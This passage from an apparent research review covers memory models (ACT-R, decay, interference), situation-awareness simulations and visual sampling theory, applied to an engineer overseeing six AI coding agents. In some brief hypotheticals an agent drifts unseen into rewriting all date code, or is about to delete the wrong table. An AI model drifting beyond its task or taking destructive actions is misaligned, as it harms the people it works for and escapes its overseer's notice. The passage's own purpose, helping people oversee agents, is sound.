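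Fisher and his co-authors also found that raising the decay rate sometimes raises activation in the shortcut, when it should always lower it. Researchers therefore can't use the shortcut to measure how quickly different people forget. Petrov (2006), in *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, adds that the shortcut misses the brief boost a memory gets just after each use, which could matter a good deal when a question comes a few seconds after an update.

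None of this supports the idea of a separate memory for changing facts. Schoppek needed only to show that Venturino's scores can be explained without one, and a rough model can do that. But the model's fit gives little reason to trust its particular numbers outside the original task.

### Why rehearsing an old value can do harm

Schoppek's model assumes that people repeat only the value that has just arrived, and he argues that this is a good strategy. Repeating earlier values as well would make those memories so strong that new ones could hardly compete. A newer memory is also more likely to be current.

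Rehearsing an agent's state can make a previous-state error more likely after that state changes. Suppose the engineer sees at 10:05 that Agent 6 is updating the image library, and thinks of this twenty times over the next five minutes. At 10:10 the agent moves on to the payments library, and the engineer thinks of that only twice before getting distracted. Under the full ACT-R equation, the odds for the image library at 10:15 are about eight times those for the payments library.

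The advice is easiest to apply to a single agent. Once its state changes, the engineer repeats the new state and stops repeating the old one. It is less clear what the engineer should do about the other five. Repeating agent 4's current state should help until that state changes and does harm only afterward, but the engineer can't know in advance which agent will change next.

Schoppek bases this claim on the wider theory, in which people retrieve the strongest memory, and says future research should test it. The claim doesn't follow from his equations. In them, interference depends on how many current values share an attribute, not on how often the person has rehearsed each one, so extra rehearsal can only help.

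The equations also don't predict which wrong answers people give. Previous-state errors were common in Venturino's experiment, but outdated values don't compete with current ones in the model. Schoppek considered letting every value of an attribute compete, whether current or not. Of the twelve most recent memories, about six would then belong to each attribute in a task with two attributes, three in a task with four, and two in a task with six. Interference would therefore be worst when people had the fewest values to follow, which is the opposite of what happened.

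Decay could keep old values from interfering, since older memories are usually weaker. But with a realistic amount of noise, an old value will sometimes be stronger than the new one, and Schoppek expected this to cause more interference than the data showed. He wondered whether the mind actively suppresses outdated values. So the model predicts that people will most often misremember old states and states described in the same terms as others, but it can't predict which wrong answers they will give.

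### Forgetting as part of keeping up to date

Altmann and Gray, in *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*, treat forgetting as helping people follow a changing situation. In their example, memories of earlier parking spots make it harder to remember where you parked this morning, and would interfere less if they had faded. In their functional decay theory, people start to forget a value as soon as they have stored it, so that it will be weak by the time the next one arrives.

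They studied this with a task that has only one changing fact. On each trial, people saw a row of identical digits, such as "222222". Depending on the current instruction, they judged either whether there were more than five digits or whether the digit was greater than five. Each instruction appeared once, then vanished, and another replaced it after 7 to 13 trials. A typical session had 384 instructions and 3,840 judgements, so people had many old instructions to confuse with the current one.

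From the second judgement after an instruction, people became slightly slower and less accurate with each trial until the next instruction. Altmann and Gray attribute this to the memory of the instruction fading. Interference could also explain it, because each trial adds an event as well as half a second of delay.

The theory makes a more specific prediction about how long people need to store an instruction. If they store it too weakly, using it will keep making it stronger, and it won't have faded when the next instruction comes. Altmann and Gray suppose that people do just enough initial work for the fading to level off at the end of a run. They count time in trials, with one retrieval per trial. After E repetitions at the start and R retrievals during the run, activation is:

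B = ln(2(E + R)/√R)

The slope of this curve is 1/(E + R) − 1/(2R), which is zero when E equals R. An average run has ten trials, so people should repeat the instruction ten times at the start. At ACT-R's figure of a tenth of a second per repetition, this takes one second.

People spent 850 milliseconds on the instruction, and about 124 milliseconds more on the first judgement than on the second. Altmann and Gray add these to get 974 milliseconds, and call the match with the prediction striking. The match is looser than that, because they subtract ordinary processing time only from the judgement, and some of the 850 milliseconds must also have gone on recognising the word and pressing a key. They also make the convenient assumption that fading levels off exactly at the end of the run. Still, people spent about twice as long on the instruction, which needed only a key press, as on a judgement,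 so something beyond reading it was taking up time.

Altmann and Gray conclude that when a value changes every five seconds, a person supervising machines needs to attend to it for about one second each time. They warn that awareness could collapse if new values arrive before people have time to store them and let the old ones fade. Taken literally, their estimate implies that nobody could follow six agents that each change every five seconds, because storing the changes would take six seconds out of every five. They say their figures need heavy qualification and could be off by a factor of two.

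Their later *Forgetting to Remember* (2002) adds that the rate of decay adapts to the rate of updates. If so, a person used to fast agents would forget each state sooner than a person used to slow ones. That would be useful unless one of the fast agents got stuck and the person had to remember its state for an hour. In *An integrated model of cognitive control in task switching* (2008), interference from old instructions is the main obstacle to retrieving the current one. This model is much closer to Venturino's previous-state errors than Schoppek's equations are, because the old values compete directly with the new one.

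Both accounts depend on people storing each update as a separate event. If people overwrote a single record for agent 6, no old value would remain to interfere. In *Episodic versus Semantic Memory*, Sims and Gray examined how much the theory depends on that assumption by exploring other ways people might store the instruction.

### Remembering what you meant to do

A supervisor also has to remember their own intentions, such as "go back to agent 2's log after answering agent 1". Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals theory applies the same ideas to these intentions. Earlier theories often gave goals a special store that returned the right goal at the right time. Altmann and Trafton removed this store from ACT-R and treated goals as ordinary memories that fade and compete, with the strongest goal directing what the person does next.

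A new goal has to be stronger than the old goals still in memory. A person strengthens it by concentrating on it for a moment, but too much concentration causes trouble later, because the goal is still strong when it is out of date. Altmann and Trafton worked out how much concentration is best for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first plan where to put all the others, and so keeps setting goals aside and returning to them.

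In the data, a new goal came up about every seven seconds. In the model, concentrating on a goal for half a second was too little, because the player lost it several seconds before the next one arose. Three seconds was too much. Doubling the time spent on every goal raises the activation of each old goal by 0.69 but the new goal's peak by only 0.35, because the new goal also ages while the player is strengthening it, so the new goal stands out less.

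The best range was one to two seconds. Players took 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, but that time also included working out the next goal. The result is compatible with the theory but isn't a hard test of it, and Altmann and Trafton call it a ballpark prediction. Schoppek's twelve rehearsals would take 1.2 seconds at the same tenth of a second each, and his updates also came every seven seconds. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence because the two models share most of their equations.

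According to the theory, once newer goals have replaced an old one, the old goal is too weak in memory to be recalled without a reminder. The person must have the reminder in their attention both when they put the goal aside and when they return to it, since otherwise the reminder and the goal never become linked. The reminder must also be linked to few other goals.

If the engineer leaves agent 2's log to answer agent 1, the name of the failing payment test would be a good reminder, provided it is on the screen both before the engineer leaves and after they return. The word "running" would be nearly useless because it also applies to four other agents. The few seconds between an alert and the engineer turning to it are therefore valuable, because they give the engineer time to link the reminder to the interrupted work.

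*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the memory for goals theory to cases where a person must remember to do something when a particular cue appears. For example, an engineer might need to remember to check the invoices when agent 3 reports that it is done.

The need for a reminder also helps explain some results from tracking tasks. Schoppek points out that an attribute is a good cue when each engine has a different one, because the newest value of that attribute is always the right answer. An engine's name is a weaker cue because the values that go with it keep changing. A fixed place on the display can be a strong cue. In one experiment by Hess, Detweiler and Ellis, it removed the interference that normally occurs when several objects share an attribute.

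### Decay or interference

All these models include decay, the weakening of a memory with time alone. Many psychologists doubt that decay exists, or at least that it matters much. If memories do decay, the engineer's memory of agent 4's state gets worse during a half-hour in which nothing happens, but if only interference causes forgetting, that memory should last until other news arrives.

The classic evidence for decay came from Peterson and Peterson, who asked people to remember letters while counting backwards. People remembered less after longer delays, and Peterson and Peterson attributed this to decay because numbers are unlike letters. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) question that interpretation because counting backwards in threes requires holding a number such as 743 in mind, which may have interfered with memory for the letters.

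According to Hardt's *Decay happens*, most researchers favour interference as the explanation for forgetting in long-term memory. Wixted (2004) writes that researchers once almost universally rejected decay but have since readmitted it as a possible factor. The dispute over short-term memory is more active, and each side has claimed victory in published papers.

Altmann and Schunn (2002), in *Integrating Decay and Interference*, called the choice between decay and interference a false dichotomy. Altmann and Schunn (2012), in *Decay Versus Interference*, supported that position by re-analysing an experiment that textbooks present as evidence for interference. In that experiment, Waugh and Norman (1965) showed people lists of digits at either one or four per second. The last digit on each list had also appeared earlier, and people had to say which digit followed it the first time. They did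 much worse when more digits had come in between, but the speed of the list made no overall difference, whereas decay should have made the slow lists harder.

Altmann and Schunn noticed that people remembered early digits better from fast lists and late digits better from slow ones. Decay and interference together would produce this pattern. On a fast list, the early digits have had less time to fade before the test. On a slow list, they have faded more, so they interfere less with the late digits. The two effects roughly cancel out, so speed makes little difference to average recall.

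Altmann and Schunn's model used the ACT-R decay equation for a single use, −0.5 ln(t), and let all the digits compete. It fitted the 18 data points far better than a model in which speed had no effect, with odds of 1,274 to 1 in its favour, but those odds compare it with only that one rival. Altmann and Schunn acknowledge that people may have had more time to take in each digit on the slow lists, as Massaro had proposed in 1970. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and judging by the statistics, there were only four subjects. They also argue that without something like decay, old memories would accumulate until the system stopped working, and that their opponents haven't explained how people avoid this.

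Some evidence from other tasks counts against decay. Mehlhorn, Taatgen and colleagues (2011) compared several memory models of how people diagnose a problem from clues that arrive one by one. A model in which clues in working memory don't decay made the best predictions in both experiments. This needn't contradict Altmann and Gray, because a doctor still needs the first symptom when the fifth arrives, whereas agent 6's first library is of no use once the agent has moved on. But the result does suggest that decay may depend on what people are trying to do, which a fixed decay rate of 0.5 can't capture.

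### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Venturino's experiment can't distinguish the effect of the number of values from the effect of their age, because the two rose together. A better version would vary the speed of the updates separately from the number of updates, as Waugh and Norman did with digits.

Suppose everyone follows six values with different attributes, but some people get an update every 3.5 seconds and others every 14. The experimenter asks about a value that arrived six updates ago and is still current, so it is 21 seconds old for the fast group and 84 for the slow group. With Schoppek's settings, the chance of retrieving it is 84% in the fast group and 72% in the slow group. If only intervening updates cause forgetting, the groups should do equally well.

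The experimenter could also keep the age fixed at 42 seconds and ask about a value followed by either three or twelve updates. Pure decay predicts no difference, while ordinary interference predicts worse memory after twelve. Schoppek's equations also predict no difference, because their interference factor depends only on how many current values share an attribute. This comparison would therefore test his version of interference as well.

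The slow group must not get extra time to study or rehearse. Each update could stay on the screen for two seconds in every group, with a simple task filling the rest of the interval. Berman and colleagues' objection applies to any such task, so the experiment should ideally run twice, once with a task that resembles the values and once with a very different one, such as judging whether a tone is high or low. If people forget more over longer intervals only when the task resembles the values, interference is the likelier cause.

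Schoppek's advice about rehearsal needs its own test. Two groups could rehearse aloud, one repeating only the newest value and the other repeating all the current values in turn. If he is right, the second group should give more out-of-date answers, especially when they had repeated the old value many times before it changed. Rehearsing aloud would also let the experimenter count the rehearsals and use the actual number in the model instead of the fitted value of twelve.

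## Computer models that simulate a supervisor or estimate what the supervisor knows

ACT-R's equations give the strength of a memory once a person has formed it. To predict what a supervisor will know about six agents, a model also has to predict which agent the supervisor looks at, when, and what they take in. Researchers have built such models for two purposes. Designers can use a simulated supervisor to test a planned system and see which facts the supervisor misses. A finished system can also keep a running estimate of what its real supervisor believes and use it to select what to show them. The second use is harder because the estimate has to be accurate for a particular person at a particular moment, whereas a designer only needs to know how people do on average.

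### How a simulated driver answers questions

Rehman (2020), in *Modelling Level 1 Situation Awareness in Driving*, built QN-ACT-R-SA, a program that drives a simulated car and answers questions about the traffic. QN stands for "queueing network", in which one task waits until the other is done if both need the same part of the simulated mind. This lets the program steer and watch for hazards at once. The program models only perception, the first level of situation awareness.

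The program uses SEEV, a model of attention named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, to choose where to look. Rehman left out salience and effort for simplicity. Expectancy is how often something new happens in an area, and value is how much the area matters to the driver's tasks. These tasks are steering, keeping a safe speed and distance, and watching for hazards. For each area, the program multiplies expectancy by value for each task and adds the results.

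In light traffic, the road ahead scores 0.474, the roadside 0.144, the mirrors 0.090 and the dashboard 0.027. Dividing each score by the total gives the road ahead 64.5% of the looks and the dashboard less than 4%. In dense traffic, more happens in front of the car, so the road ahead gets 75.2% and the mirrors' share drops from 12.2% to 8.6%. The program chooses each look at random, using these percentages as probabilities.

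The program then stores the important details it finds there, such as a car's colour, lane and distance. Each memory strengthens and fades as in ACT-R. When the experimenter asks a question, the program tries to retrieve the answer. It can fail because it never looked or because the memory has faded.

Rehman compared the program with people in three studies, which gave four sets of results.

| What people did | Average human result | Typical error of the model |
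|---|---|---|
| Answered questions during pauses, on quiet and busy roads | 71.9 out of 100 | 3.5 points |
| Answered questions after the same drives | 73.8 out of 100 | 6.1 points |
| Braked for hazards on the road or beside it | 1.49 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Answered questions during pauses in an earlier study of cruise control and phone use | About 72 out of 100 | 4.9 points |

The errors are small, but the tests were fairly easy to pass. For the questions on quiet and busy roads, the model only had to match two averages. In the study of cruise control and phones, Rehman gives a standard deviation of 4.76 points for the driving conditions. If this is the spread between the conditions' averages, a model that predicted 72 every time would have done about as well as the simulation. Rehman does report that the simulated scores rose and fell with the human ones, which would not happen with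 a constant prediction.

A designer could build a similar model of the engineer with six coding agents, replacing the mirrors and dashboard with the rows of the status screen. The simulated engineer would never learn that agent 3 is rewriting all the date code, because the screen doesn't show it. Discovering this before building the screen would be useful, but the simulation would include drift only if the designer had already thought of it.

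### Commanders and call signs

*Situation Awareness of Commanders* (Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez, 2004) describes a simulated commander that is closer to the engineer in one respect, because it gets its information from software agents. Three of these agents act as scouts in a simulated battle and report enemy positions, with errors. The commander, an ACT-R model, matches the reports to known enemy formations, then infers the positions of the units the scouts missed. Another program pauses the battle and tests the commander with eight SAGAT questions.

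In Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez's simulation, the simulated commander scored 7 out of 8 when each scout had a 35% chance of leaving something out, and 5.8 when the chance was 80%. The scouts were also in different places and less accurate in the second run, so omissions may not account for the whole drop. Four of the eight questions were about the commander's own troops, which a separate agent reports on. If the commander got all of those right both times, its score on the enemy fell from 3 out of 4 to 1.8, a proportionally larger drop than in the total score. Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez left the comparison with human commanders for later, so these results apply only to the program.

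Khosroshahi and Salvucci (2016), in *A Model of Visual Location Learning*, studied a smaller problem, how people remember where things are on a screen. Their ACT-R model scans the objects, rehearses their positions and recalls them later, and they report that it accounts for people's performance in two studies. A companion paper, *A Preliminary Model of Situation Awareness in a Cognitive Architecture*, covers one experiment with labels like air traffic call signs and another with shapes of different sizes, colours and patterns. The objects never moved, so the model has not been tested when an old position competes with a new one, which is what produces previous-state errors.

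### Predicting awareness from what a person did

Other models start from a record of a real person's behaviour. Kim and Myung (2016), in *A Predictive Model of Situation Awareness with ACT-R*, wanted to predict each of Endsley's three levels separately, and criticised an earlier model by Liu and co-workers for giving only one overall score. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes that earlier model, in which a pilot counts as having perceived something once its activation passes a threshold.

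Kim and Myung asked fifteen people with no experience of air traffic control to land seven simulated aircraft on the runways of two airports. The researchers paused the task twice for questions. On average, people correctly answered 59% of the perception questions, 63% of the comprehension questions and 54% of the projection questions.

The researchers then reviewed video recordings and calculated three percentages for each person. To predict perception, they used the share of looks that went to objects relevant to the person's current goal. To predict comprehension, they used a similar share but gave recent looks more weight, as base-level activation does. To predict projection, they used the share of the person's comparisons between two aircraft that involved a pair that might actually collide.

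Among eleven of the participants, these percentages accounted for 78%, 71% and 74% of the variance in scores at the three levels. For the other four, the predictions were off by 4.5%, 12.6% and 4.8%. This is impressive for such simple measures, and they predict differences between individuals, which Rehman's model doesn't try to do. But four people is a very small test, and the measure for projection works only if somebody already knows which aircraft are on course to collide. An engineer's screen doesn't show whether agents 3 and 5 are heading for a conflict.

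In *A Preliminary Study of Modeling Driver Situational Awareness*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2022) predicted more specifically whether a driver was aware of a particular object. Their model, which also combines SEEV with ACT-R, was right 78.3% of the time. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model can score well by always giving the more common answer. A fairer measure is how often the model would rank an object the driver was aware of above one they weren't, which is about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

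### A drone display that allows for forgetting

In *Equipping the ACT-R cognitive architecture with a temporal ratio model of memory*, Ilbeygi, Kangavari and Golmohammadi (2019) used predicted forgetting to choose what to show a person controlling a swarm of drones. They replaced ACT-R's account of forgetting, which they considered out of date, with one called SIMPLE (Scale-Independent Memory, Perception and Learning).

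In SIMPLE, people fail to recall something because they can't tell it apart from other memories, not because the memory fades with time. Two memories are harder to tell apart when the ratio of their ages is close to 1. Suppose the engineer saw agent 6 updating the image library at 10:05 and the payments library at 10:10. At 10:11 the memories are six minutes and one minute old, a ratio of 6 to 1, so the newer one stands out. By 10:40 they are 35 and 30 minutes old, a ratio of 7 to 6, and the engineer could easily mix them up. This offers a reason for previous-state errors, which Schoppek's equations did not.

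The drone interface used the combined model to estimate what its user had probably forgotten and chose information accordingly. Ilbeygi and colleagues tested it in simulation with both subjective and objective measures and report that it significantly improved users' situation awareness. But the improvement wasn't significant with three drones, and the forgetting model made more difference with five, which they attribute to the greater load on the user. This makes sense, since a person who can remember everything doesn't need reminders, but results for three and five drones are a narrow basis for predicting what would happen with ten. A significant result also doesn't show whether the improvement is large enough to justify building a model of the user's memory.

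### Inferring beliefs from what a person could see

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) used a computer game in which a person and a robot cook soup in a shared kitchen. The person sees only the part of the kitchen in front of their character. A program keeps a map of what the person should believe and updates it whenever something comes into the person's view. The researchers assumed that the person notices each thing that comes into view and remembers it until they see something newer, so the program does not account for forgetting.

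The game paused every 30 seconds for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people online and kept the 30 who had taken the task seriously. The program's predictions of their answers were between 55% and 75% accurate on average, counting near misses as half right.

Kolb and Feigh found that assuming a person knew the true state of the whole kitchen predicted their answers about as accurately as working out what they had been able to see. Changes usually came into view soon after they happened, so people had little chance to form outdated beliefs. They gave wrong answers mainly because they hadn't noticed something, had misunderstood it or had forgotten it, and the program allows for none of these.

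The researchers also limited what the robot could see in 14 different ways and found no significant loss of accuracy. In another comparison, GPT-4 answered the questions from the program's map at least as well as the researchers' hand-written rules did. That could matter for coding agents, because nobody could write rules in advance for every question about what an engineer knows. A language model could at least try to answer such questions, given a record of what has been on the engineer's screen.

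Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved from the kitchen game to a realistic simulated house in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A person comes home, finds that most of their things have moved, and walks through the rooms while a robot follows. The robot detects objects with its camera, judges which way the person is facing from their posture, and guesses their route when they are out of sight. It uses this information to estimate where the person thinks each object is.

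The estimates were off by an average of 0.36 metres per object. The "person" was a simulated character that noticed everything in its field of view, so this figure measures how well the robot could reconstruct what the character had seen rather than how accurately it could estimate human beliefs. Perfect information about the objects, the character's posture and its route didn't reduce the error. Kolb and colleagues attributed the remaining error to the simulator, the method for matching objects and the robot's limited view.

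They also had the robot choose which misplaced objects to mention before the person began an activity such as cooking. When a language model judged each object separately, 77% of the robot's alerts were useful, but it mentioned only 41% of the objects it should have. When the model judged the whole list at once, the robot mentioned 86% of them, but only 56% of its alerts were useful. Kolb and colleagues prefer the separate judgements because they expect people to mind wrong alerts more than missing ones. That is probably true of a misplaced spoon, but an engineer would accept several useless alerts to be warned that agent 1 is about to delete the wrong table.

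### Deciding whether to remind the engineer about agent 4

A reminder system has to weigh these drawbacks each time it decides whether to send a reminder. Suppose agent 4 plans to publish its help pages as soon as they are finished, and the engineer intends to check them first. The engineer opened agent 4's plan 400 seconds ago and again 100 seconds ago, and is now concentrating on agent 2's log.

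With ACT-R's usual decay rate, those two looks contribute 1/20 and 1/10, for a total of 0.15 and an activation of about −1.90. Rehman sets the threshold for retrieval at −1.5 and the noise at 0.4, so the chance that the engineer remembers the plan is:

P = 1/(1 + e^((−1.5 + 1.90)/0.4)) ≈ 0.27

This leaves a 73% chance that the engineer has forgotten. Suppose an engineer who has forgotten has a 40% chance of not looking at agent 4 again before it publishes, and correcting unchecked pages would take 12 minutes. A reminder that always works would then save 0.73 × 0.40 × 12, or about 3.5 minutes on average. If breaking off from agent 2's log takes two minutes, the system should remind the engineer. If the chance of forgetting were below about 42%, the reminder would save less than two minutes on average, so the system should not give it.

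The weak point of this calculation is that the system can't observe what the engineer is thinking. If the engineer silently thought about the plan 25 seconds ago, the total rises to 0.35, the chance of remembering goes up to about 75%, and the expected saving falls to 1.2 minutes. The reminder would then lose more time than it saved. With Schoppek's settings, a noise of 1 and a threshold of 0, the chance of remembering is 13% without the extra thought and 26% with it, so the system should give the reminder either way. The decision depends on settings that researchers chose for drivers and fire engines. It also depends on the minutes and the 40%, which are invented here, and a real system would have to estimate those too.

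The system could also delay the reminder. If agent 4 needs another ten minutes, a reminder when the engineer closes agent 2's log would disrupt the engineer much less than one now, and would still come in time.

Whenever the reminder comes, it should give agent 4's current plan instead of repeating what the engineer last read. If the plan has changed since then, the engineer's belief is out of date, however well they remember it. The system can detect this without a model of memory by checking whether the plan changed after the engineer last looked at it. For many tools, this check would be a better starting point than a forgetting equation. It wouldn't help with agent 3, because that agent's drift appears in neither the record of changes nor the record of when the engineer looked.

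### Averages, new tasks and AI agents

Rehman says that QN-ACT-R-SA models drivers as a group. On the quiet and busy roads, its typical error was 3.5 points, but the standard deviation of the human scores was 21.1, so even a perfect prediction of the average would be far off for many individuals. That matters a great deal for a system deciding whether one engineer needs a reminder, though hardly at all for a designer choosing between two screens. Such a system could learn about the engineer by asking occasional questions, but each question would refresh the memory it was meant to test.

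Few researchers have tried their models on a new task without adjusting them. Kim and Myung's four extra participants did the same task as the other eleven. Rehman's comparison with the earlier study of cruise control and phones comes closer, but Rehman had to choose new attention weights for drivers using a phone. Hough, Stevens and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence from a radar-monitoring task in which they varied the number of targets and added friendly ones as distractors. Their ACT-R model used mostly default settings and still matched patterns in people's performance across the conditions. A model with fewer adjustable settings is less likely to fit the data by chance, although matching a pattern is easier than matching its size.

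A model that treats everything visible as noticed would do worse with coding agents than it did in the kitchen. If the engineer opened a 300-line log for four seconds, the model would count every line as read. Kolb and colleagues suggest instead using a degree of confidence that the person noticed an object, based on how long it was in view and at what angle. For a log, eye tracking could measure how long the engineer looked at each line.

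None of these studies tested a model on people supervising AI software agents. The drone interface study comes closest. A first test could log what several developers look at and what their agents do, pause the work occasionally to ask the developers about each agent, and compare their answers with the model's predictions. It should also compare the model with two very simple baselines. The first would predict that developers know everything, an assumption that worked as well as inferring beliefs in the cooking game. The second would predict that they have forgotten any agent they haven't looked at for ten minutes.

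## What theory says about fast-changing and hidden states

Even a supervisor with a perfect memory would be wrong about some agents, because an agent's state can change after the supervisor last looked, and parts of it may never appear on the screen. Theory about changes between looks deals with how often a person has to look, and theory about hidden states deals with how much a person can infer from what the display shows.

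### How often a dial needs a look

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering. It covers signals that vary smoothly, such as the position of a pointer on a dial. If the fastest part of the movement repeats W times a second, a person who takes readings at regular intervals needs at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct the whole movement. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) applies this rule to an ideal observer of instruments. A pointer whose fastest swings take four seconds has a W of 0.25, so the observer needs to look at it at least once every two seconds.

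Senders published a test of the idea in 1964, which Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe. Five undergraduates watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days. The faster a dial moved, the more often they looked at it, almost exactly along a straight line:

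looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The slope is close to the 2 that the theorem requires. However, the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed its limit, not reconstruct its movement. Senders and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that the pointers all swung equally widely and had equally distant limits. To do the task well, the students therefore had to look at faster dials proportionally more often, whether or not they were reconstructing the movement.

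The result also changed when there were more dials. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, and the line became much flatter:

looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

On this line, the fastest dial got about half the looks that the theorem requires, and the slowest got more than three times as many as it needed. Senders thought the students might have been overloaded, or might have forgotten where the slow pointers were and gone back to check. The students could have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the looks they needed. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the four-dial and six-dial results differ.

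The total amount of movement can't explain it either. The values of W add up to 1.2 in both experiments, so the theorem requires 2.4 looks a second in each. According to the fitted lines, the students with four dials made about 3.1 looks a second and those with six made about 1.8. The two groups differed in age and practice, so the number of dials may not be the whole reason. Still, a supervisor who takes on more agents may divide looks among them less well, even if the total amount of change stays the same.

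### Looks that depend on the last reading

Senders doubted that people look at regular intervals, because someone who has just seen a pointer near its limit has good reason to look again soon. He couldn't test this because his equipment didn't record the pointers' positions together with the students' eye movements.

Eisma and colleagues did so with 86 university students, who each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. After only 20 seconds of practice, the students on average looked at fast and slow dials about as often as Senders's participants had. But they were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also tended to look at pointers that were moving fast, and Eisma and colleagues suggest that they noticed the movement in their peripheral vision.

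The slope of the line also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. The students caught only about half of all crossings within half a second. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of its crossings, compared with about 47% or more on each of the others.

The engineer with six coding agents gets much less help from the screen. Agent 2's row still reads "running" on its ninth failed attempt, so no change in peripheral vision prompts the engineer to look as the problem gets worse. The engineer has to decide when to check without that cue.

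Elkind worked out a rule for such decisions in the 1966 report. Suppose agent 1's work puts a varying load on the shop's database, and the engineer wants to know if the load rises more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal. The current load is a good guide to the load a few seconds from now but a poor guide to the load in an hour. If the correlation falls to 37% in ten minutes and keeps falling at the same rate, then after t minutes:

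expected load = (current load) × e^(−t/10)

uncertainty = √(1 − e^(−2t/10))

Load is measured in standard deviations, with zero as normal. The engineer should look again when the expected load plus twice the uncertainty reaches the limit of 1.5, at which point there is a 2.3% chance that the load is over the limit. The engineer can wait 4.1 minutes if the load is normal now, but only 54 seconds if it is already halfway to the limit.

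The rule controls the chance of being over the limit at the next look, so a brief crossing between looks could go unnoticed. It also gives odd results when the limit is far above the normal load. If the limit were two standard deviations above normal, an engineer who saw a normal load would never have to look again, because the chance of being over the limit would never exceed 2.3%.

### The average chance of a stale belief

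Most facts about a coding agent change suddenly rather than moving smoothly towards a limit. For example, an agent is copying records, and then it is waiting for an answer. The sampling theorem doesn't apply to sudden changes at random times, because a change can always happen just after the supervisor looks. But it is possible to calculate how often the supervisor's belief will be out of date.

Suppose an agent's state changes at random, r times a second on average. The chance that it hasn't changed t seconds after the last look is e^(−rt), so the chance that the engineer's belief is stale is 1 − e^(−rt). If the engineer checks the agent every T seconds and a colleague asks about it at a random moment, the last look is equally likely to have been any time from 0 to T seconds ago. Averaging over those times gives:

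average chance of a stale belief = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

An engineer who checks six agents in turn, for 30 seconds each, returns to the same agent every 180 seconds. If each agent changes every five minutes on average, rT, the average number of changes between checks, is 180/300, or 0.6, and about 25% of the engineer's beliefs are stale, which is one or two agents. If each changes once a minute, rT is 3 and about 68% are stale, or about four agents.

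The table gives the calculated share of stale beliefs for other speeds. These are not measurements of real people.

| Average time between changes | 15 seconds per check | 30 seconds per check | 60 seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 5 minutes | 14% | 25% | 42% |
| 1 minute | 48% | 68% | 83% |

When changes are rare, the share of stale beliefs is roughly rT/2, where r is the rate at which each agent changes and T is the time between checks on it, so checking twice as fast almost halves that share. Checking faster helps less when changes are frequent. For example, if the agents change every minute, an engineer who shortens each check from 30 seconds to 15 still has almost half of their beliefs out of date.

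The calculation assumes that the engineer takes in an agent's whole state with each look and remembers it perfectly. Real supervisors miss and forget things, so they would do worse. The calculation also assumes that the engineer gets no alerts and can't predict the changes. If agent 6 moves to a new library every five minutes, an engineer who knows the order can work out where it is without looking. Agents that change in bursts produce fewer stale beliefs than the formula predicts, because several changes close together make a belief out of date only once.

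The formula also counts a belief as stale after any change, even if the agent has since returned to its earlier state. Suppose an agent switches at random between "running" and "waiting", at the same rate in both directions. If the engineer looks every three minutes, they would be wrong about 21% of the time when the agent switches every five minutes on average, and about 42% when it switches every minute on average. The formula gives 25% and 68%, which are higher because it ignores that an even number of switches leaves the belief correct.

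How quickly an agent's state changes depends on which part of it the engineer needs to know. Agent 4 may move to a different help page every minute but change its overall approach only once an hour. An engineer who checks it every three minutes will usually be wrong about the page, but will be wrong about the approach only 2.5% of the time. For many decisions, it would be better to keep track of the approach and look up the page when needed.

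### Checking the busiest agents more often

It seems sensible to spend more time on the agents that change most often. Suppose three agents change every minute on average, the other three change every five minutes, and the engineer can make two checks a minute in total.

| How the engineer divides the checks | Agents that change every minute | Agents that change every five minutes | Stale beliefs overall |
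|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Every 3 min | Every 3 min | 46.6% |
| In proportion to their rate of change | Every 1 min 48 s | Every 9 min | 53.6% |
| To get the fewest stale beliefs | Every 2 min 41 s | Every 3 min 25 s | 46.4% |

Checking agents in proportion to how fast they change works worse than checking them all equally often, and even the best division of checks barely improves on equal checking. What the engineer learns about a fast agent is soon out of date, while what they learn about a slow agent stays true for longer. If an agent changes every few seconds, even frequent checks do little to keep the engineer's belief about it up to date.

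This differs from Senders's rule because his ideal observer wants to reconstruct every movement of every dial, which takes more readings for faster dials, whereas the table shows only how many of the engineer's beliefs are true at a random moment.

It also treats every stale belief as equally harmful. In a model that Jaime Carbonell published in 1966, looking at one instrument delays looking at all the others, so the observer should choose the instrument with the greatest risk. Eisma and colleagues explain that this risk combines the harm from missing a problem with the chance that one has developed since the last look.

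Suppose agents 1 and 4 each run into trouble about once an hour. The engineer checked agent 4 ten minutes ago, so there is a 15% chance that it has run into trouble since then. Fixing the help pages would take five minutes, so the expected repair time is about 0.8 minutes. The engineer checked agent 1 only two minutes ago, so the chance is 3%, but repairing the customer database would take 500 minutes, which makes the expected repair time about 16 minutes. The engineer should check agent 1 next, even though the engineer's belief about agent 4 is more likely to be out of date.

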